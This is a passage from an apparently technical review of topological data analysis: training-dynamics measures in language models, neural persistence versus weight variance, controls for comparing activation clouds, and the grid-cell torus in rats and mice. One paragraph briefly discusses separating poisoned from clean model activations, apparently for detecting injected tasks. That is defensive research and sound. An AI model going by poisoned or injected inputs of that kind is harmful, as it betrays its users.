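Most of the movement came early. In checkpoints saved every five steps, the velocity rose to a peak within roughly the first 20 steps, then fell. For 11 of 12 combinations of model and training objective, the share of movement in the first third of training was significantly higher than when the checkpoints were randomly reordered. In three of the models, runs with three random seeds followed nearly the same curve. These results are good evidence that the early burst is real. But the reordering test concerns only timing, so any measure with one early jump, including total variance, could pass it.

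The evidence that different objectives leave different topological signatures is much weaker. During the early burst, Malhotra and colleagues compared nine runs per model, three for each objective, and found no separation between objectives (p-values of 0.92 to 0.998). They report that the objectives separate by the end of training, but that result comes from one run per objective, so the differences could be ordinary variation between runs.

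A Gaussian baseline also shows that some statistics are not very informative on their own. An isotropic Gaussian cloud of the same size and dimension produced about 238 loops and an H0 entropy of about 5.07, close to the entropies of the fine-tuned models. Subsamples of 160 points have 159 finite H0 bars, so the highest possible entropy is ln 159, or about 5.07, which matches the Gaussian value. Malhotra and colleagues therefore rely on changes across the full set of statistics rather than on this entropy alone.

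### Why the H1 measure may stay raised

Malhotra and colleagues also tracked the movement of the cloud's centre, the total variance and the mean pairwise distance, and all three showed the early burst. In Gemma 3 1B, the movement of the centre and the change in variance had fallen to their lowest level by about step 35, while the H1 velocity stayed raised. They conclude that persistent homology detects continuing reorganisation that these simple measures miss.

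The simple measures are averages, so small movements in opposite directions cancel, whereas the Wasserstein distance adds up the size of every bar's movement. Suppose that late in training each pairwise distance changes by an independent random amount of typical size η. The mean over the 31,125 pairs among 250 points then changes by only about η/176. If 238 bars each shift by about η, the Wasserstein distance is about 15η. The H1 measure would therefore stay raised even if the remaining movement were random.

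Normalisation may add to the contrast, because each curve is drawn relative to its own peak and the H1 peak may be artificially low. A bar never has to contribute more than half its persistence to the distance between two diagrams, because it can be matched to the diagonal instead. A loop born at 69.4 that dies at 71.6, as in the Mistral data, reaches this limit when it is enlarged by about 1.6 per cent. Larger changes during the burst would barely increase the distance, which would make the later movement look larger in comparison.

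Sampling noise is another possible cause. Two random subsamples of 160 from the same 250 prompts share only about 102, so their diagrams differ even if the model has not changed. If the subsamples change between checkpoints, this noise keeps the velocity above zero. The comparison with reordered checkpoints doesn't measure this minimum. A direct check would compute the distance between the diagrams of pairs of subsamples from one checkpoint, or use the same prompts at every checkpoint.

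Even with fixed prompts, the H1 measure should be compared with a non-topological measure that doesn't average away small movements. One option is the root mean square change in pairwise distances, after rescaling both point clouds to the same mean distance. If this also stays above its floor after step 35, the activations are still moving relative to each other, but persistent homology isn't needed to detect it. If it falls to its floor while the H1 velocity stays above the sampling floor, the case for a topological measure is much stronger.

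### Neural persistence and the variance of weights

The clearest example of a topological measure with a simpler explanation concerns a network's weights instead of its activations. Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, treat the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix as the points of a graph and the weights as its edges. They divide the absolute values of all weights by the largest one in the network, then add edges from the strongest to the weakest and record when components merge. This gives a maximum spanning tree, the counterpart of the tree behind H0 deaths. With one permanent component, the neural persistence of a matrix is

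$$\mathrm{NP}=\Bigl(1+\sum_{w\in\text{tree}}(1-w)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

They normalise this value for the size of the matrix and average it over the layers.

Rieck and colleagues found higher neural persistence in networks trained with dropout or batch normalisation, two techniques that often improve performance on new data. They also proposed ending training when neural persistence no longer rises, a rule that requires no validation data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this rule on average ended training about half an epoch earlier than the usual rule, and accuracy was 0.08 percentage points lower.

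The neural persistence paper also tested a simpler measure, a norm of all the weights, as a stopping rule. It never triggered, and the paper infers that neural persistence captures information otherwise hidden among the weights. But this result doesn't rule out other simple measures.

In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) proved bounds on neural persistence that depend mostly on the largest weight in each row and column of the weight matrix. From these bounds, they identified the variance of the weights and the concentration of large weights in particular rows or columns as the two main influences on neural persistence. Shuffling the matrix entries separates the two because it destroys any concentration but leaves the variance unchanged.

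They trained networks with two to four weight matrices on three image datasets, 20 times for each configuration. In the first matrix, which receives the image, shuffling the weights significantly changed neural persistence in 60 of 72 tests. In later matrices, shuffling caused no significant change in any test, and most differences were below 0.02, about the size of the variation between training runs.

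In the deep networks, neural persistence was roughly linear in the logarithm of the weight variance. Variance also worked about as well as neural persistence for deciding when to stop training. Using it meant training for two epochs longer on average, with slightly higher accuracy. It was also about as good at distinguishing networks with dropout or batch normalisation. In networks with only one weight matrix, shuffling the weights did change neural persistence substantially, so it does reflect structure in those networks.

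Girrbach and colleagues then designed a replacement, deep graph persistence. It standardises the weights in each layer and follows paths through the whole network instead of averaging over layers. It had no practical advantage as a stopping rule, but a version that includes activations was better at detecting corrupted images. The table shows how often each method detected a batch of 100 corrupted handwritten digits.

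| Method | Gaussian noise | Blacked-out pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Neural persistence applied to activations and weights | 37% | 62% |
| The same, after standardising each layer | 75% | 58% |
| Whole-network paths, without standardising | 68% | 56% |
| Whole-network paths and standardising | 79% | 58% |

For Gaussian noise, standardising alone accounts for most of the improvement, so removing differences in mean and variance can make a topological measure more useful. However, detection of blacked-out pixels became slightly worse.

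### Comparing topology after matching simpler properties

Shuffling worked for weights because it changed their arrangement without changing their variance. A comparison of activations needs an equivalent step that keeps the simpler differences between two conditions, such as scale or variance, and removes everything else. If the topological difference remains just as large, those simpler differences are enough to explain it.

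| Property that may differ | Effect on mean H0 death | Effect on number of loops | How to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of points | Falls as points are added | Usually rises | Use equal subsamples without duplicates |
| Overall scale | Changes in proportion | None | Divide each cloud by its mean pairwise distance |
| Covariance | Rises when more directions share the variance | Usually rises with it | Gaussian data with each condition's own covariance |
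| Clusters | Usually falls as points gather | Can rise or fall | Artificial data that keep the clusters |

Rescaling each condition separately removes a real difference in scale. That is the purpose here, but researchers should still report the difference as a separate finding. If mean H0 death still differs after rescaling, the difference reflects how the points are arranged rather than their overall scale.

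Whitening would match the covariances but also enlarge the noise. A safer test is to generate a Gaussian cloud for each condition with that condition's mean and covariance, draw subsamples of the usual size, and compute the same statistics. Suppose the real poisoned clouds have 166 fewer loops than the clean ones. If the poisoned Gaussian clouds have 160 fewer than the clean Gaussian clouds, covariance explains nearly all of the difference. If they have only 20 fewer, clusters, uneven density or some other structure must account for most of the rest. TaskTracker has enough activations for this test, but a study with only 250 prompts would have to limit it to the leading principal components.

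Researchers can also compare two classifiers, one trained on the mean pairwise distance, total variance, mean nearest-neighbour distance and shares of variance in the leading components, and the other on these measurements plus the barcode statistics. Both should use the same subsamples, with training and test prompts separated before subsampling. If the first classifier already reaches 100 per cent accuracy, researchers can reduce the subsamples from 4,096 points to 50 or 20 to leave room for improvement. A consistent gain from the barcodes on new prompts would show that they add information, but not that the activations contain a particular shape.

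The same comparison would be useful for image classifiers. *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method of Naitzat and colleagues to images unlike the training data, and looks for topological signs of these images in the layers of ResNet18. Such images may also produce activations of a different size or spread. If a threshold on the length of the activation vector identifies them equally well, a monitoring system can apply it to each image as it arrives, without collecting a batch or computing a barcode.

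## The torus in grid-cell recordings: a detected shape under repeated tests

Researchers who look for a shape in a network's activations rarely know which shape to expect. Grid cells, a type of neuron in the brain, are an exception, because theorists predicted that their joint activity would lie on a torus years before anyone could record enough cells at once to check. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) found the torus in rats, and later studies have tested much of their analysis.

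### Why grid cells should produce a torus

A grid cell fires when the animal is in any of several places, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells belong to groups called modules, in which all cells have the same lattice spacing and orientation but differ in offset. When the animal moves by one lattice step, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate. The module's joint activity therefore depends only on where the animal is within one rhombus-shaped tile of the floor. Matching points on opposite sides of the tile produce the same activity, and gluing those sides together gives a torus, which has one component, two loops and one void.

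In this point cloud, each point is the activity of a module at one moment, and each coordinate is the firing rate of one neuron.

Cells with regular enough lattices would produce a torus in an open arena whatever causes their firing. Continuous attractor models, in which connections between the cells permit only certain joint patterns, make the more informative prediction that the torus should persist during sleep and in places where the surroundings distort the lattices. Feedforward models, in which the pattern comes from the cells' inputs, can also produce a torus, but Gardner and colleagues argue that only attractor models predict the same torus in all these conditions.

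### From spikes to a barcode

Gardner and colleagues recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and identified six modules by clustering cells with similar periodic firing in an open arena. They excluded cells that also responded strongly to head direction, which left 65 to 149 cells per module in the first open-arena recordings. Selecting cells for their periodic firing in the arena already makes a torus more likely to appear in the recordings made there. The table lists the remaining steps.

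| Step | What Gardner and colleagues did | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Replaced each spike with a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 ms (25 ms in slow-wave sleep) and sampled every 50 ms | Reduces spiking noise but makes successive points similar |
| Selecting moments | Kept the 15,000 moments with the highest average firing | Removes near-silent moments but can create a hole |
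| Reducing dimensions | Standardised the data and kept six principal components | Removes noise, along with any structure in other components |
| Downsampling | Kept 1,200 points with strong links to many others | Removes stray points but also rarely visited parts of the torus |
| Changing the distance | Converted the strength of links between neighbours into distances | Evens out density but can keep holes open longer |
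| Persistent cohomology | Computed the barcode with Ripser | Gives the same barcode as persistent homology |
| Shuffling | Shifted each neuron's activity by a random time, 1,000 times | Breaks the coordination between neurons |

Smoothing makes the 15,000 points far from independent. Even if a neuron's spikes were completely random, its smoothed rates at successive points, 50 ms apart, would have a correlation of about 0.78. Shuffling preserves this smoothness because it moves each neuron's whole record as a block. Smoothness alone therefore can't explain a torus that is absent from the shuffled data.

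The choice of six components has a theoretical basis. A hexagonal pattern is a sum of three waves whose directions differ by 60 degrees, and each wave needs a sine and a cosine. Gardner and colleagues also found that components beyond the sixth were much less related to the rat's position. They acknowledge that they needed the reduction to six components to demonstrate the torus firmly.

Downsampling and the new distance both use link strengths from UMAP. If d_ij is the cosine distance between points i and j, the strength m_ij and the new distance D_ij are

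$$m'_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}/\sigma_i},\qquad m_{ij}=m'_{ij}+m'_{ji}-m'_{ij}m'_{ji},\qquad D_{ij}=-\ln m_{ij}.$$

The width σ_i makes the values m'_ij for a point's k nearest neighbours add up to log₂ k, so it is larger where points are sparse. The value of k is 1,500 for downsampling and 800 for the final distance. If neither of two points is among the other's k nearest neighbours, the strength is zero and the distance is infinite, so the filtration never joins them directly. This could delay the filling of a hole.

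The torus also appears when density is handled in other ways. In *Alpha shapes and optimal transport on the sphere*, Carlsson and DePaul (2024) replaced the density-based downsampling and the steps taken from UMAP with an alpha complex of about 200 points, and obtained exactly the Betti numbers of a torus from the same recordings. They had to choose three parameters, but the result is good evidence that the torus does not depend on the UMAP-derived distance.

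The cohomology step used arithmetic modulo 47 so that the barcode can distinguish a torus from a Klein bottle. With the even-and-odd counting used for the square in the first section, both have Betti numbers (1, 2, 1). Modulo 47, the torus's numbers are unchanged, but the Klein bottle's are (1, 1, 0).

### The torus during running and sleep

In the open arena, each of the six modules had one long H0 bar, two long H1 bars and one long H2 bar. These were longer than any bar in the same dimension from 1,000 shuffled datasets. Gardner and colleagues call this comparison a heuristic. The comparison rules out explanations based on each neuron's own firing pattern, but other kinds of coordination between neurons could also produce bars longer than those in the shuffled data.

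The torus also appeared on a wheel-shaped track, where the lattices of individual cells were less regular. It appeared in five of six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. Module S1, with only 72 cells, showed no torus in either kind of sleep. Module R1 showed none in slow-wave sleep when the analysis included all 111 cells, but one appeared in a subset of 69 cells that tend to fire in bursts. Gardner and colleagues defined this subset from firing in the open arena, not from the sleep barcodes, although they analysed three subsets separately.

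A barcode alone can't identify a torus, because a sphere with two separate circles attached has the same Betti numbers. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the two long H1 bars to assign two circular coordinates to each moment. Most cells fired around a single position on the resulting torus. When they fitted the coordinates separately in the arena and on the track, a cell's two positions were on average 31.5 degrees apart, compared with 135.8 degrees after shuffling the cells. The arena and sleep positions differed by about 30 degrees.

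Torus position, decoded from the other cells using coordinates fitted in a different environment, also predicted each cell's firing. In at least five of six modules, it was a better predictor than the rat's actual position in the arena. These results are stronger evidence than the barcode because a false torus would be unlikely to predict the firing of a cell left out of the decoding.

Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, looked for the torus in mice running on a wheel. They grouped neurons by correlations in their firing, without using the animal's position, so they did not have to select cells by their hexagonal firing patterns. One group of 211 neurons had the barcode of a torus both in an open arena and on the wheel, and its cells kept the same positions on the torus in both settings. Running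 on a wheel is one-dimensional, so the animal's path alone cannot explain a two-dimensional torus.

Hermansen and colleagues found the same structure in mice running along a virtual track, in groups as small as 25 neurons. They searched 118 further recordings and found 17 more such groups, which they identified by how well the cells' firing matched an ideal hexagonal torus. The count is therefore not an independent test of the shape. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the rat study, but the mouse recordings came from separate experiments, some of which used a different recording method, calcium imaging.

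### How many neurons a torus requires

Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, measured how detection depends on the number of cells. They simulated grid cells along a real rat's path, computed firing rates in 5,000 intervals of 0.2 seconds, and kept 1,000 widely spread points. They sorted the H1 bars by length, found the largest gap between successive lengths, and counted a success when exactly two bars lay above it. They repeated this on 100 simulated datasets for each setting.

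Detection was reliable with about 20 idealised cells, or about 80 cells with realistic spiking noise. The smaller modules recorded in the rat study had close to 80 cells, but Kang and colleagues warn that real recordings may need substantially more. Their criterion is easier to meet than the one in the rat study because it does not test for the void.

Adding neurons compensated for spiking noise and small firing fields, but not for large irregularities in the lattices. Detection also failed when the lattice spacing exceeded the size of the arena, because the path no longer covered a whole tile. When the simulation included cells unrelated to the lattice, detection remained reliable as long as there were fewer than two such cells per grid cell.

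Kang and colleagues replaced the signals of individual cells with random weighted sums of signals from many cells. This mixing destroyed the visible lattices, but they still detected the torus about as often as before. The result is encouraging for artificial networks, where single neurons often respond to several unrelated features.

### Spike timing and the choice of active moments

Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, reanalysed the open-arena recordings with a score called toroidality, calculated separately for H1 and H2. An idealised copy of each barcode keeps the two longest H1 bars and the longest H2 bar, and shrinks all the others to the shortest length in their dimension. The score is 1 minus the bottleneck distance between the barcode and this copy, after rescaling both so that the distance lies between 0 and 1. For example,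 if all H1 bars begin at the same scale and have lengths of 1, 0.9 and 0.3, plus many of 0.01, the third bar must shrink by 0.29 and the score is about 0.71.

Even a barcode with only one long bar in H1 would score close to 1 there, because this score doesn't penalize the second-longest bar for being short. For some of their simulations, di Sarra and colleagues used a stricter copy in which the second bar is as long as the first.

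Module S1 passed the shuffling test in the open arena, but its scores were only 0.60 for H1 and 0.34 for H2. Including the cells tuned to head direction lowered the H1 score of module R1 from 0.75 to 0.23 on the first recording day. The torus can therefore be much clearer in some significant results than in others.

Di Sarra and colleagues then moved each spike by a random amount, called jitter. As the jitter increased, toroidality changed little at first and then dropped sharply. The table gives the jitter at which the first of the two scores fell most steeply, with all grid cells included.

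| Module and recording | Lattice spacing | Cells | H1 score before jitter | H2 score before jitter | Critical jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, day 2 | 58 cm | 189 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 103 ms |
| Q1 | 70 cm | 97 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 179 ms |
| Q2 | 99 cm | 66 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 250 ms |
| R2, day 1 | 85 cm | 168 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 294 ms |
| R2, day 2 | 79 cm | 172 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 428 ms |
| R3, day 1 | 121 cm | 149 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 484 ms |

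The lattices of individual cells stayed nearly as regular as before, even at jitters that destroyed the torus. Rat R moved at 13 to 16 cm per second on average, so a jitter of 103 ms corresponds to about 1.3 cm and one of 484 ms to about 8 cm. Blurred positions are therefore unlikely to explain the loss of the torus. The critical values are closer to the periods of two brain rhythms, theta (about 125 ms) and eta (about 250 ms), and di Sarra and colleagues propose that these rhythms make the torus detectable.

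They tested this with 75 simulated cells that had perfect lattices and otherwise random spikes. With a shared rhythm, toroidality was high. Without one, it was lower and varied more between runs, and the void usually appeared only around the time the loops disappeared. Average toroidality was also high with a single rhythm at any frequency they tried, so the simulation doesn't show that theta or eta is special.

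Selecting the most active moments explains much of this difference. When di Sarra and colleagues chose 15,000 moments at random from the real recordings, toroidality fell sharply. Random selection gave average scores of 0.16 for H1 and 0.10 for H2 in simulations with a rhythm, and 0.81 and 0.67 in simulations without one, where it did much better than selecting the most active moments.

When cells share a rhythm, their most active moments tend to fall at its peaks, when many cells fire according to position. Without a shared rhythm, the most active moments are more often those when several cells happened to fire more than expected, so selecting them favours noise. The simulated rhythm was also very strong and silenced all the cells about half the time. Random selection would then include many near-silent moments, which look alike at every position, and the density-based downsampling would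 tend to keep them.

The rhythm matters for detection with this pipeline, but the simulations don't show that the torus requires a rhythm. Kang and colleagues detected two loops in simulated cells without any rhythm. Theta is also weak in slow-wave sleep, but four of the rat modules still had a torus then. Hermansen and colleagues found the torus in calcium signals too, although these outlast spikes by hundreds of milliseconds, which largely blurs theta. Di Sarra and colleagues limit their conclusions to the open arena.

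They also report that critical jitter increased with the strength of eta relative to theta. The evidence is weak because it comes from only six recordings in two rats, and even the strongest of the three correlations (r² = 0.55) has a p-value of about 0.09.

*Correction* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) later replaced duplicated panels in a figure showing tests of the score on artificial tori with added noise. It doesn't change the results from the recordings.

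### Which tests carry over to artificial networks

The torus is well supported for grid-cell modules, mainly because cells keep their positions on it between running and sleep and because it also appears in mice running on a wheel. The clarity of any one barcode depends much more on preprocessing than this overall evidence does, especially on which cells and time points the analyst selects. Failing to detect a torus in a small module is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

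Gardner and colleagues also obtained the expected barcodes from two simulated attractor networks. The networks' connections were designed to produce a torus, so this result confirms that the pipeline can detect one but doesn't show that training would create one.

Selecting the most active moments in a recording corresponds to selecting activation vectors with large norms in a neural network. Purvine and colleagues did this by taking the highest-norm activation from each image. Repeating the analysis with randomly chosen activations would show how much the result depends on that choice. If the shape disappears, the claim should cover only high-norm activations until another method finds the shape in the others.

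The prediction test also transfers directly to network activations. A researcher can fit circular coordinates on one set of prompts, decode a new prompt's position from most of the neurons, and predict the activations of the neurons left out. For a proposed ring of hours, the researcher should compare these predictions with predictions from the hour named in the prompt. The new prompts should also differ from the first set in wording and subject, as the rats' track differed from their arena.

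Only recurrent networks have a close counterpart to sleep, because they can keep running without input. Networks without spikes have no exact counterpart to spike jitter, although one could shift each neuron's activations by a few tokens within a text. In artificial networks, researchers can also do something that was not done in any of these recordings. They can move an activation to another position on the proposed shape and check whether the output changes as predicted, as in the weekday experiments.
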